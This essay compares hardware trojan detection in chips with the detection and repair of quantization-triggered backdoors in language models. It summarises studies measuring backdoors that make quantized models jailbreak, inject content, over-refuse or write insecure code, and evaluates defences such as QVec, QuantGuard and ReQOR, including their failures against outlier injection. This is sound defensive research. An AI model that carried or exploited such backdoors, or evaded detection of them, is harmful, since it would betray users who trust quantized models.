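Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed a way to use these effects against a dishonest foundry. The tester runs the same inputs through a few chips from a batch and records a trace of each chip's power use over time, or of its temperature or electromagnetic emission. The tester then takes these chips apart to confirm that they can serve as golden chips. The fingerprint is a statistical model, built from their traces, of a sound chip's power use and how much it varies from chip to chip. The tester then runs the same inputs through each remaining chip and checks whether its trace fits the fingerprint.

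Only the first few chips are lost, whereas microscope inspection destroys every chip it checks.

A chip's trace at time *t* is roughly

*r*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *v*(*t*) + *e*(*t*) + *τ*(*t*),

where *s* is the average trace of sound chips, *v* is this chip's ordinary departure from that average, *e* is measurement noise and *τ* is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a sound chip. Repeating the measurement and averaging the results shrinks *e*. It does nothing to *v*, which is the same every time.

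Jin and Makris report in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that Agrawal and colleagues put trojans into RSA encryption circuits, and that the trojans ranged from 0.01% to 1.4% of the main circuit's size. The trojans drew too little of the total power for simple power comparisons to detect them, so Agrawal and colleagues used the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which splits the differences between power traces into patterns and ranks them by how strongly they vary.

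In a made-up example, trojan-free chips differ by about 5 units in their overall power level, but by only 0.02 units in a finer pattern, such as the difference in power between two particular moments. A trojan that adds 0.1 units at one of those moments is too small to detect in the overall level, but it changes the finer pattern by five times the normal spread.

Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans roughly 0.1% to 0.01% the size of the main circuit, but they used power simulations, not manufactured chips. They warn that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designing the chips differently.

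### Process variation

The term *v* exists because no factory makes two identical chips. Transistors come out slightly different in size and electrical behaviour, so each has its own speed and power consumption. Engineers call this process variation. Wei, Nahapetian and colleagues note in *Gate Characterization Using Singular Value Decomposition* (2012) that it makes every chip unique, and that ageing keeps changing a chip throughout its life. If a trojan's effect is smaller than process variation in everything the tester measures, better instruments won't help the tester detect it.

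The tester also has to choose a limit beyond which a chip counts as suspect. A tighter limit catches more trojans but also rejects more sound chips.

Jin and Makris measured delay instead of power, because a trojan that is a tiny part of a chip can be a large part of its path. They simulated 990 trojan-free chips and 800 with trojans, varied the delay parameters by up to ±7.5%, and recorded 10,432 path delays per chip. For each of the circuit's 64 outputs, they reduced the delays to three numbers and drew the smallest convex shape that contained all the trojan-free chips. They treated a chip as suspect if it fell far outside at least one of the 64 shapes.

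The method caught all 600 chips whose trojan inserted a comparator into a path, although the comparator took up only 0.13% of the circuit. The other 200 chips contained a counter that was attached to a signal but inserted nothing into its path. The method caught only 36% of these chips, although the counter was about six times as large. How a trojan connects to the circuit can therefore matter more for detection than its size.

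Jin and Makris don't report a false-alarm rate with the 100% figure. They used all 990 trojan-free chips to draw the shapes and describe no test on other trojan-free chips.

### Comparing one part of a chip with another

Much of process variation affects a whole chip in the same way. If a chip's transistors all conduct slightly better than usual, its adder and its subtractor will both draw more current. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing* (2010), used this to make one region of a chip the reference for another. They choose inputs that keep one region busy and the others quiet, measure the supply current *I* for each region in turn, and calculate for every pair of regions

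*S*ᵢⱼ = (*I*ᵢ − *I*ⱼ) / *I*ᵢ.

Multiplying both currents by the same factor leaves *S* unchanged. Suppose the adder normally draws 10 units and the subtractor 8, so *S* is 0.2. On a chip that draws 20% more current everywhere, they draw 12 and 9.6, and *S* is still 0.2. A trojan that adds 5% to the subtractor's current lowers *S* to 0.16 on both chips. The total current would not reveal the trojan on the first chip, because 18.4 units is within the range of 14.4 to 21.6 for trojan-free chips that vary by up to 20% either way.

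Random differences between individual transistors mostly average out when many switch together, and in the simulations about 50 gates were enough. Variation that changes gradually across a chip does not cancel completely, but neighbouring regions share most of it. Dividing the chip into more regions helps engineers locate the trojan and makes the test more sensitive, because the trojan then accounts for a larger share of the current in its own region.

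Du and colleagues simulated trojans that took up less than 0.01% of the circuit, while the voltage at which transistors switch on varied by up to 20%. They detected 94.1% of the infected arithmetic units and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the sound ones. For a digital filter, the figures were 93.4% and 2.3%. When few chips are infected, even a 0.9% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged chips are sound. If 10 arithmetic units in 10,000 were infected, the test would flag about 9 of them along with about 90 sound ones.

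They also tried the method on real hardware, using ten FPGAs programmed with a small processor. Two of the ten contained a trojan that took up 0.08% of the area. Both stood out clearly, and the measurements placed the trojan in the subtractor. But ten chips are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, particularly as the researchers set the limit using the same eight trojan-free chips.

Self-referencing reduces the effect of process variation but still needs a reference. The normal values of *S* and the limit come from chips known to be sound or from extensive simulation.

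### Using the design as the reference

Vakil, Behnia and colleagues (2020), in *LASCA*, need no golden chip because they trust the design. Design software predicts the delay of every path, but not accurately enough to reveal a trojan, partly because foundries keep improving their processes after releasing the data the software relies on.

LASCA trains a small neural network to predict the error in each path's predicted delay from 48 properties of the path, such as the number and strength of its gates and the length of its wires. The training measurements can come from the suspect chips because a trojan affects only a few of the thousands of paths, so the network learns the general shift in the foundry's process and not the trojan's effect. Including 40 trojan-affected paths in the training data made little difference to the results. LASCA flags a path if its measured delay differs from the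 corrected prediction by more than four times the network's typical error.

To limit process variation, Vakil and colleagues sort the chips into fast, normal and slow groups and average each path's delay over many chips in a group. Averaging 100 chips cuts the random part of the variation to about a tenth. The method assumes that the foundry put the trojan into every chip. If only a few chips had the trojan, averaging would hide it. Agrawal and colleagues' method instead checks each chip separately.

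In simulations of three circuits, LASCA caught about 80–89% of the paths that contained a payload gate, and a smaller share of those with only a trigger attached. It wrongly flagged 0.11–0.39% of clean paths. Because these rates are per path rather than per chip, testing 20,000 paths in a trojan-free design at a false positive rate of 0.15% would produce 30 false alarms.

### Electromagnetic tests with no reference

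Three papers from early 2026 assume that the tester has neither a chip known to be trojan-free nor the design. In January, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*, recorded the electromagnetic emission of an AES encryption circuit on an FPGA. They cut each recording into short windows, identified the frequencies present and looked for those that stayed consistent over 500 runs. A statistical program then counted how many groups the results fell into. They repeated the analysis with windows of different lengths.

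They reasoned that a circuit without a trojan goes through different phases of work, so the number of groups should change with the length of the window. A trojan that is always on adds a constant signal, which should keep the number steady. The one trojan they tested, which continuously leaks bits of the encryption key, behaved as expected. The program found about three groups over a range of medium window lengths when the trojan was present, and a generally higher and more variable number when it was not.

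The March paper, Tahghigh and Salmani's *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), tests a leakage trojan of the same type and a ring oscillator, a loop of 101 gates that switches constantly and is unrelated to the encryption. This time, the number of groups stayed close to ten, the maximum the researchers allowed, with the leakage trojan, but seldom reached ten with the trojan-free circuit. With the ring oscillator, it often reached ten in short windows and less often in long ones.

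The same type of trojan thus produced unusually few groups in the January paper and unusually many in the March paper. In both, the number of groups varied less when the trojan was present, as the researchers had predicted, but a tester with a single unknown chip would not know how little variation is suspicious. Both papers compare the infected circuit with a clean version of itself, which the tester is supposed to lack. Neither gives an error rate, and the March paper acknowledges that such measurements are sensitive to probe position and noise.

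In a February companion paper, *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) put four triggered trojans into AES, two that leak the key and two that disable encryption. Their program looks for two distinct groups among the traces of a single chip. The smaller group may come from moments when a trojan was active. In one test, a trojan switched on about halfway through 1,000 inputs and stayed on, and the two groups were far apart.

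This method works only if the trojan is active during a substantial share of the measurement. The researchers expect that a triggered trojan may show up in only 2–5% of traces, but their decision rule treats a chip as suspect only if the average probability that a trace lies outside the main group is at least 0.20. With well-separated groups, a trojan active in 5% of traces would produce an average of about 0.05, and the chip would pass. None of the three papers therefore shows that a tester can find a dormant trojan without a reference. For dormant trojans, the evidence still comes from methods that assume either some chips or the design can be trusted.

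### What a tester could measure on a model

The direct counterpart of side-channel fingerprinting for a neural network would be to measure how much power or time a computer uses to run it, but this would probably reveal little. Changing a model's weights usually leaves the number and order of calculations the same, so a manipulated model should take about as long to produce each word as a clean one of the same design. Power consumption depends slightly on the values being multiplied, but it is a noisy way to learn about weights whose exact values are in the model file. A harmful answer may take longer to generate than a refusal, but a tester who can time the answer can usually also read it.

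Seo and colleagues use no power or timing measurements in their study of quantization-triggered backdoors. Such measurements might be useful when a model runs on a sealed device or someone else's server and the user can't open the file. Even then, they would mainly help the user detect a dishonest converter by checking whether the operator is running the promised model.

Measurements inside the model are more promising. Chip engineers measure from the outside because they can't easily read a chip's internals. But a user who has the source model and its quantized version can read every weight in both and record the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. There is almost no measurement noise, because the same file and input give the same activations apart from tiny floating-point differences between computers.

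### Giving two versions of a layer the same input

Running one prompt through both versions of the model and comparing their activations layer by layer may not show where a difference began. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a large difference at layer 20 may have arisen at layer 3.

Seo and colleagues avoid this by giving the full-precision and quantized versions of one module (a single step of the network, such as a multiplication by a matrix of weights) the same input. They take the input from a run of the quantized model. For module *m* and input *x*, the same-state discrepancy is

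*c*ₘ(*x*) = *f*_F,ₘ(*x*) − *f*_Q,ₘ(*x*),

where *f*_F,ₘ is the full-precision version of the module and *f*_Q,ₘ the quantized one. The ordinary difference between the two models at that point is the sum of this discrepancy and a part inherited from earlier modules:

*f*_F(*x*_F) − *f*_Q(*x*_Q) = [*f*_F(*x*_Q) − *f*_Q(*x*_Q)] + [*f*_F(*x*_F) − *f*_F(*x*_Q)].

Here *x*_F and *x*_Q are the inputs that reach the module in the full-precision and quantized models.

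Suppose a module has two weights, 0.17 and −0.62, which quantization rounds to 0.2 and −0.6. Its inputs are 1 and 2 in the quantized model but 1.1 and 1.9 in the full-precision model, because earlier layers have also changed. The module outputs −1.000 in the quantized model and −0.991 in the full-precision model, so rounding seems to have almost no effect on it. But when the full-precision module receives the quantized model's inputs, it outputs −1.070. The same-state discrepancy is therefore −0.070, which was nearly cancelled by a difference of 0.079 inherited from earlier layers.

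Self-referencing on chips has a similar purpose. Du and colleagues remove the variation that two regions share, and Seo and colleagues remove the differences a module has inherited, so that a local change is easier to see.

A real module outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, so each discrepancy has a direction as well as a size. Seo and colleagues collect discrepancies while the quantized model responds to harmless prompts, 50 of them in the main experiments. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the direction in which the discrepancies are strongest, then the next strongest, and so on. If the strengths are *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, the leading direction's share is

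*σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …).

The share is close to 1 when rounding pushes the module's output along nearly the same line every time, and low when it pushes the output in many different directions.

### Clean and compromised models

Seo and colleagues compared three compromised models with clean versions of the same models to find out whether a backdoor changes these measurements. Each compromised model came from a different published attack and had a different planted behaviour. A defender would not have the clean versions, which the researchers used only for this diagnosis.

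They first compared activations in the ordinary way, including inherited differences. In the representative cases they examined, quantization shifted activations further from their full-precision values in the compromised models than in the clean ones. The layers that shifted most differed from case to case.

The next table gives the same-state results, averaged over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. The last column compares the leading directions in the clean and compromised models. A value of 1 would mean they were identical.

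| Model and planted behaviour | Size of discrepancies, compromised ÷ clean | Leading direction's share, clean | Leading direction's share, compromised | Overlap of leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, content injection | 1.21 | 25.2% | 40.0% | 0.325 |
| Gemma-2-2B, jailbreak | 1.17 | 22.4% | 32.1% | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal | 1.15 | 16.2% | 32.0% | 0.134 |

The discrepancies were only 15–21% larger in the compromised models, but they were much more concentrated. The leading direction's share rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and the direction changed. The total number of directions stayed almost the same.

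In an ordinary model, the rounding errors of thousands of weights mostly cancel, but a backdoor needs many of them to add up to a particular change. A backdoor could therefore change the direction of the errors far more than their overall size. Similarly, Agrawal and colleagues could learn little from a chip's total power and had to look at finer patterns.

The jailbreak result is the closest parallel to detecting an idle trojan because the difference appeared on harmless prompts, even though the model misbehaves when it receives a harmful request. A trojan's trigger slows a signal even when it doesn't fire, and the manipulated weights similarly take part in every calculation, whatever the prompt. The comparison included no backdoor that needs a secret phrase, so it doesn't show whether harmless prompts would reveal one.

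### Quantization error as process variation

Ordinary quantization error resembles process variation in one important respect. Both are innocent differences, present in every specimen, that can hide a malicious one.

Chips and models differ in other respects. A tester can only estimate a chip's process variation, but can calculate a model's quantization error exactly by subtracting one set of weights from the other. This doesn't help detect a quantization-triggered backdoor, because the backdoor works through the quantization error itself. A chip trojan's effect is added to the variation, so removing the variation leaves the trojan. Removing the quantization error also removes the backdoor, which is useful for repair but leaves nothing to detect.

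Chips made to one design differ by chance (process variation), and Agrawal and colleagues learned the normal range from a few trojan-free chips. Quantization gives no comparable set of varying copies, because quantizing a model twice with the same program and settings normally produces the same weights. The normal range has to come from other clean models instead, and these differ for many reasons besides chance, including their design, training and quantization format. The spread among clean models is therefore a better counterpart to process variation than the quantization error of any one model.

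Seo and colleagues' results cover only three clean models, so they show little of that spread. A limit anywhere between 25.2% and 32.0% on the leading direction's share would have separated all three compromised models from the three clean ones. But that gap is 6.8 percentage points wide, and the clean models differ from one another by as much as 9 points, so a fourth clean model could easily fall on the wrong side of the limit. Zero false alarms in three clean models would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false-alarm rate as high as 63%. The size ratio is even less useful as a test, because calculating it requires the clean version of the model.

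The published separation is therefore evidence that these backdoors leave a measurable trace, but it does not establish a detector with a known false-alarm rate. The most important missing control is a harmless fine-tuned model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, as the attacks did, so some of the difference may come from the additional training rather than the backdoor. A set of harmless fine-tuned versions of one original model, all quantized in the same way, would be the closest equivalent to Agrawal and colleagues' sample of trojan-free chips.

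A detector would also have to work against attackers who know about it. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to keep the discrepancy weak on harmless inputs, and they call this an important direction for future work. They did not need a detection limit themselves, because a user can apply their repair to any quantized model without first deciding whether it is compromised.

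## Hardening and repair without detection

Defenders can also skip the search for a trojan or backdoor and change the chip or model to leave no room for hidden behaviour or stop it from working. They then have no detection threshold to set and no alarms to investigate, but the protection adds overhead to every chip or model, including those nobody has tampered with.

### Leaving a trojan no room

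An attacker at a foundry needs space on the chip to add a trojan. A chip's cells sit in rows of small slots, and many slots stay empty because a tightly packed layout is hard to wire. The attacker can put the trojan's gates in those slots and run its wires through any free routing space. Designers can make insertion harder by leaving as few empty slots and as little free routing space as possible.

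Many earlier defences filled the empty slots with filler cells, which compute nothing, or spare cells, which engineers keep for late corrections. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can remove these cells because the chip works without them.

A contest tested how well designers could protect a layout without fillers or spares. It used an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Four blue teams, totalling 23 designers, spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening the layouts of six cryptographic circuits. A red team of three specialists spent about 1,080 hours devising 36 trojans and ways to insert them.

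The rules were close to those of commercial design. A hardened layout had to compute the same results as the original, meet its timing limits and break no design rules, which specify the shapes a factory can make reliably. The organisers accepted 247 submissions and recorded 250 failures, mostly on additional technical checks meant to catch trivial defences.

The blue teams shrank the chips, moved cells to break up gaps, lengthened some wires and added working components. The fullest layouts had cells in 88–95% of their slots, depending on the circuit, compared with 53–84% before hardening. Most teams did this without making the design worse in other respects, but every layout still had some empty slots.

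The CAST encryption circuit was among the hardest to protect because nearly half of its slots were empty at the start. Only Team B, the eventual winner, eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent slots. The red team's two gentler methods failed to insert one of the trojans into Team B's layout, but a more aggressive method, which could also move existing cells, inserted it without breaking a design rule.

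Across the contest, the aggressive method inserted all 36 trojans into every protected layout, but nearly always with design-rule or timing violations. A factory probably could not make a chip that breaks design rules, so the attacker would have to fix the violations first. After the contest, the red team improved its techniques and tried again on the best layouts from the top three teams.

| Blue team | Insertions with no violations, contest techniques | Insertions with no violations, improved techniques | Average design-rule violations, before → after improvement |
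|---|---|---|---|
| A (third place) | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 52 → 35 |
| B (first place) | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 21 → 8 |
| C (second place) | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 10 → 7 |

The winning team's layouts were the easiest to attack without breaking design rules. The organisers had kept the red team's techniques fixed during the contest, so the ranking measured only how well each defence held against those techniques. The other 90 insertions broke design rules, but an attacker might be able to fix a few violations by hand, and each automated attempt took only tens of minutes.

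Knechtel and colleagues conclude that even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. Hardening also works only against an attacker who adds circuitry to a trojan-free design. It doesn't stop a trojan that only alters existing components, and it can't remove one that a vendor has already built into a circuit block.

### Making weights round differently

A transformation-triggered backdoor doesn't need empty space, because the attacker changes existing weights. The closest equivalent to a gap in a chip layout is the interval within which a weight can move without changing its rounded value. Users can't close these intervals before the attacker exploits them, because they only download the model afterward, but they can quantize it in a way the attacker didn't plan for.

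In the earlier toy model, quantization rounded a weight of 0.23 to 0.2, and the model complied with a request it should have refused. If the weight had rounded to 0.3 instead, the result for that request would have been 1.5, above the refusal threshold of 1.1, and the model would have refused. Several published repairs change how some of a model's weights round, without first checking whether the model has a backdoor.

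The simplest defense is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing. In the toy model, adding more than 0.02 pushes the weight over the boundary to 0.3, while a smaller or negative number may change nothing. Choosing *σ*, the typical size of the noise, is difficult. In tests by Seo and colleagues, a *σ* of 0.001 worked well on language models, but 0.0001 left attack success rates of up to 47.6%. At 0.01, their smallest model scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A user who doesn't know what the attack does can't measure its success rate, so they can't easily tell how much noise is enough.

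In *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), Li, Cai and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by quantization activate mainly because quantizers round each weight to the nearest available value. Their repair for image classifiers, EFRAP, learns which weights to round the other way, guided by the size of each neuron's rounding errors, while trying to preserve each layer's output. *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* (2024), by members of the same group, instead corrects the activations directly.

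*Quantization as a Malicious Task* includes an independent test of EFRAP. On a ResNet-18 that classifies images into 200 categories, EFRAP cut attack success from 97–100% to 0.3–6.8%, and accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. EFRAP did much worse in some other settings. With a different classifier at 8 bits, one attack still succeeded on 47.5% of images. With a small MobileNetV2 classifier at 4 bits, another attack succeeded on 38.6%, and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 19.5%.

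These image backdoors needed both quantization and the attacker's mark on the image. EFRAP often disabled them even when the defender didn't know the mark. This is an advantage over testing, where someone has to find the trigger first. Random noise was less dependable. One 4-bit attack on the ResNet-18 classifier still succeeded 99.2% of the time at the noise level that best balanced accuracy and security.

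QuantGuard, from *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar idea to language models. It adjusts the weights before quantization so that an unmodified quantizer rounds some of them differently. It selects the adjustments by optimization, favouring weights with large rounding errors while trying to keep the model's predictions and weights close to the originals. FlipGuard, by the same researchers, changes the weights with large rounding errors without this kind of optimization.

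### Subtracting the quantization shift

QVec, the repair in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, first quantizes the model *W* to measure how far each weight moves:

*δ* = *Q*(*W*) − *W*.

It then moves the source weights a little in the opposite direction and quantizes the result:

*W′* = *W* − *αδ*,

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. With *α* = 0.3, the toy weight of 0.23 becomes 0.239 and still rounds to 0.2, but a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.252 and rounds to 0.3. If weights are spread evenly between equally spaced values, this changes the rounding of *α*/(1 + *α*), or about 23%, of them. These are the weights that were closest to a tie. Each one ends up further from its original value than ordinary rounding would have put it, so the repair can reduce the model's accuracy.

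The direction of the correction matters as well as its size. When the researchers shuffled the values of *δ* within each layer, the best result required an *α* of about 0.8, compared with 0.2–0.4 without shuffling.

In the paper's own tests on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, QVec reduced content injection from 80–93% of answers to 0.07%. MMLU scores fell by about one percentage point in two quantization formats and seven in the third. Quantized versions of a small code-writing model wrote secure code only 3–5% of the time. QVec raised this to 77–90%, while random noise raised it to 48–67%.

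To choose *α*, the published procedure first rejects values that reduce accuracy too much. If examples of the attack are available, it then picks the remaining value with the lowest attack success rate. The paper assumes that defenders don't know the trigger or the attacker's goal, so they would often have to choose *α* without such examples.

### Restoring part of the original computation

ReQOR, by Seo and colleagues, leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction to each module's output. The correction uses the directions in which the same-state discrepancies described earlier are strongest on harmless prompts.

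For an input *z*, the repaired module computes

*f*_repaired(*z*) = *f*_Q(*z*) + [*f*_F(*z*) − *f*_Q(*z*)] *P*,

where *f*_F and *f*_Q are the full-precision and quantized versions of the module, and *P* keeps only the part of the discrepancy that lies along the chosen directions. Suppose a module should output 1.30 and 2.02, but its quantized version outputs 1.00 and 2.00. If the chosen direction affects only the first number, the repaired module outputs 1.30 and 2.00.

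In the modules that ReQOR repairs, the discrepancy depends linearly on the input, so a program can compute the correction in advance and store it as two small matrices beside the quantized weights. The user then doesn't have to keep the full-precision model running.

The repair depends on which directions are restored. In three representative cases, restoring the 32 strongest directions in each module reduced attack success to zero, while restoring 32 random directions left rates of 12%, 64% and 85%, not far below the rates without repair. Restoring only the strongest direction was also enough in these cases, which supports the earlier suggestion that such backdoors depend on many rounding errors adding up in one direction.

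### How the repairs compare

Seo and colleagues compared the repairs for language models on the same compromised models. The table's first column of attack results gives averages over 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, covering the three attacks whose undefended success rates appear near the start. The next column covers a fourth attack, Zhan and colleagues' outlier injection. Every repair also requires the source model.

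| Repair | Other information needed | Attack success, three attacks: average (highest) | Attack success, outlier injection: average | Change in MMLU, percentage points | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% (100%) | 68.2% | – | – |
| Noise, *σ* = 0.001 | Attack success rates, to choose *σ* | 1.0% (10.9%) | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 | None |
| QuantGuard | 1,000 harmless examples | 2.3% (63.0%) | 69.4% | −0.3 to +1.4 | None |
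| FlipGuard | Attack success rates, to choose its setting | 6.7% (33.1%) | Not tested | −2.9 to −0.4 | None |
| QVec, *α* = 0.3 | Attack success rates, to choose *α* | 0.9% (6.2%) | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 | None |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 50 harmless prompts | 1.7% (11.8%) | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 3% |
| ReQOR, all directions | 50 harmless prompts | 0.9% (11.3%) | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 74% |

The MMLU changes are relative to the unrepaired quantized models and come from the tests of the first three attacks. Seo and colleagues didn't measure memory use for noise, QuantGuard, FlipGuard or QVec, but these methods change stored values without adding any, so they shouldn't need extra memory.

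On the first three attacks, noise and QVec did about as well as ReQOR. ReQOR's clearest advantages were that it improved MMLU scores and needed no information about the attack. It also left clean models' general abilities intact, which matters because most models repaired without prior testing will be clean.

The comparison comes from ReQOR's own developers, and their setup may have put QVec at a disadvantage. They used *α* = 0.3 for every model, a value from the QVec paper, instead of checking accuracy and rejecting values that lowered it too much. A user can make that check without knowing anything about the attack, so QVec's MMLU losses in the table are probably larger than a careful user would accept.

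QuantGuard's results also depend on which attacks the researchers tested. Zheng and colleagues report that it reduced attack success in six language models to about the level of clean models. They tested vulnerable code, content injection and over-refusal, but not the jailbreak on which the table shows a 63% failure.

An ordinary method for improving the accuracy of quantized models is not a reliable substitute for ReQOR. Seo and colleagues adapted one such method, L²QER, and gave it the same 50 prompts and the same number of directions as the smaller version of ReQOR. It raised average MMLU scores by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points but left attack success rates as high as 60.9%. A user who saw only the higher MMLU score could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

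### When the older repairs failed

Outlier injection succeeded in eight of the nine combinations of model and quantization format that Seo and colleagues tried. Noise and QVec barely reduced its average success rate, and the rate was slightly higher with QuantGuard than with no repair. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard failed because it changes only individual rounding decisions, while outlier injection interferes with quantization more broadly.

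As in the chip contest, defences that did well against familiar attacks did much worse against a new one.

The QVec paper reports a better result against a different outlier-based attack, which the QVec team designed to defeat its own method. QVec reduced content injection in the Gemma model from 89.7% to 0.33%. It was less successful on a 4-bit image classifier, where it reduced the share of images on which the attack worked from 50.1% to 20.3%. QVec can therefore withstand some outlier-based attacks, but because it failed against Zhan and colleagues' attack, users can't assume it will withstand others.

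ReQOR with 32 directions also failed to stop some outlier-injection jailbreaks. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, they still succeeded on 22.0% of prompts in one 4-bit format and 28.7% in another. Restoring all the directions found on the harmless prompts reduced these rates to 0.7% and 1.3%.

The full repair uses so much memory that it largely defeats the purpose of quantization. Across Seo and colleagues' four main models, the repair raised the average size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. 16-bit copies of the source models would take about 4.87 gibibytes, half their 32-bit size. A user with room for the full repair could therefore run a 16-bit copy instead, though they would need to test that copy too. The 32-direction version is more practical at 2.90 gibibytes but gives weaker protection.

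### What repair assumes

These repairs use the source model as a guide to how the quantized model should behave, so they can't be expected to fix a source that already misbehaves. For example, in the Gemma setting that Seo and colleagues left out of their averages, the full-precision model already complied with two thirds of harmful requests. After ReQOR restored all the available directions, the 8-bit version complied with 70.7% of them.

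The defender must also have the source model. Someone who has only a ready-made quantized file can't calculate how quantization shifted the weights or compare the two versions of each module. The user must trust the quantizer as well. The QVec paper excludes attacks that use attacker-supplied quantization tools, such as the one by Chen and colleagues that plants a backdoor during quantization.

It is less clear how well the repairs work on language models when a backdoor also needs a secret phrase. The image results are encouraging, but none of the three behaviours Seo and colleagues tested needed such a phrase. ReQOR looks for directions that are strong on harmless prompts, so it might miss a direction that matters mainly when the phrase is present.

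### Pruning, merging and fine-tuning

All the repairs above are designed for quantization. According to *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), defences against quantization-activated backdoors are hard to extend to ordinary backdoors, and no universal defence exists yet. Extending the repairs to pruning would be a natural next step, because people who prune a model also want the smaller model to behave like the original.

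The repairs don't carry over easily to merging or fine-tuning. Both are meant to change the model, so restoring the source model's computation could erase what the user wanted to add. A repair for fine-tuned models would have to separate the change the user wanted from the one the attacker planned, without knowing the attacker's plan.

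## Trusted foundry programs

The methods described so far examine or change a chip or model whose maker may be dishonest. The US Department of Defense has also tried to control who makes its chips. Its Trusted Foundry program has paid for access to vetted chip plants since 2004, and the results suggest what users could expect from a vetted converter of neural networks.

### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

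The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2016) traces the trusted foundry program to a 2003 memo by Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, which said the country needed "leading edge, trusted commercial suppliers" of critical chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. Chip manufacturing was moving abroad, mainly to Asia. Defense officials believed that foreign suppliers gave adversaries more chances to insert malicious code and steal secret designs, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) testimony to Congress.

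The Defense Department and the National Security Agency started the Trusted Foundry program in 2004. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) records that the department signed a ten-year contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could supply the most advanced chips the government needed in a trusted setting. The government paid a fee to guarantee its access. In 2006 the department extended the program to firms with older technology and renamed it the trusted supplier program, though officials still use the original name.

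In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its unprofitable chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). A government security review did not block the deal, which closed in July 2015. The trusted foundry program, which was meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, then relied on a foreign-owned company for its most advanced chips.

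Mak told Congress that the department's strategy had covered the risks of malicious content getting into chips and secrets getting out, but not the risk of relying on a single supplier. The GAO found no near-term alternative to the former IBM plants. GlobalFoundries obtained accreditation, and in 2016 the department agreed to buy chips from it until 2023.

### What accreditation requires

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the department's chip agency, now runs the program. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind critical components. A trusted source must keep an assured chain of custody, prevent deliberate or accidental tampering, protect chips from reverse engineering, and face no reasonable threat of disruption to supply. Accreditation includes security clearances for buildings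 and staff. DMEA accredits firms for particular services, including design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging, and testing.

The requirement to use these firms comes from an instruction that the Department of Defense's *Report on Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) dates to November 2012. In critical systems, it applies only to chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. It doesn't cover standard commercial chips, which Coleman reports make up the vast majority of chips in the department's systems.

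The Defense Logistics Agency's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) lists $33.3 million for the program in fiscal year 2013. Later Department of Defense budget documents show $129.2 million for 2018 and a request for $92.7 million for 2020. These figures understate the total because the NSA also helped fund the main contract. GlobalFoundries has since won a contract with a ten-year ordering period, which DMEA values at $3.13 billion. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes it as the third ten-year contract in a row. The contract doesn't fix quantities, so the department may spend less.

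### Why so few chips come from trusted plants

By August 2014, the program had 64 accredited suppliers. Only IBM and 15 others could manufacture chips, and only IBM offered leading-edge technology, which the GAO generally took to mean features of 90 nanometres or smaller. Industry officials told the GAO that they had rarely used the other suppliers, mainly because those firms lacked the necessary technology.

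The gap remained after GlobalFoundries took over. DMEA accredited the company's 12-nanometre process in March 2023, when commercial plants were already several generations ahead. Coleman found no plan to accredit a more advanced one. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* describes the GlobalFoundries plant in Malta, New York, as the most advanced trusted foundry making chips at scale for the US military, but argues that it will not be enough.

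The department can't easily solve this with money. A leading-edge plant is expensive to build and can cost several billion dollars a year to run. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2025), defence accounts for less than 0.1% of the world chip market. Its orders are small, and some weapons need the same chip for decades, long after commercial manufacturers have moved on to newer ones. The National Academies concluded in 2024 that neither the department nor its contractors could maintain their own state-of-the-art plants, and that leading chip companies sometimes avoid defence business.

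### Splitting a chip between two plants

Split manufacturing is a way to use an advanced plant without fully trusting it. Manufacturers build a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and then adding layers of wiring. The untrusted plant makes the transistors and the lowest, finest wires, and a trusted plant adds the rest. The upper wires are wider, so the trusted plant can use older equipment.

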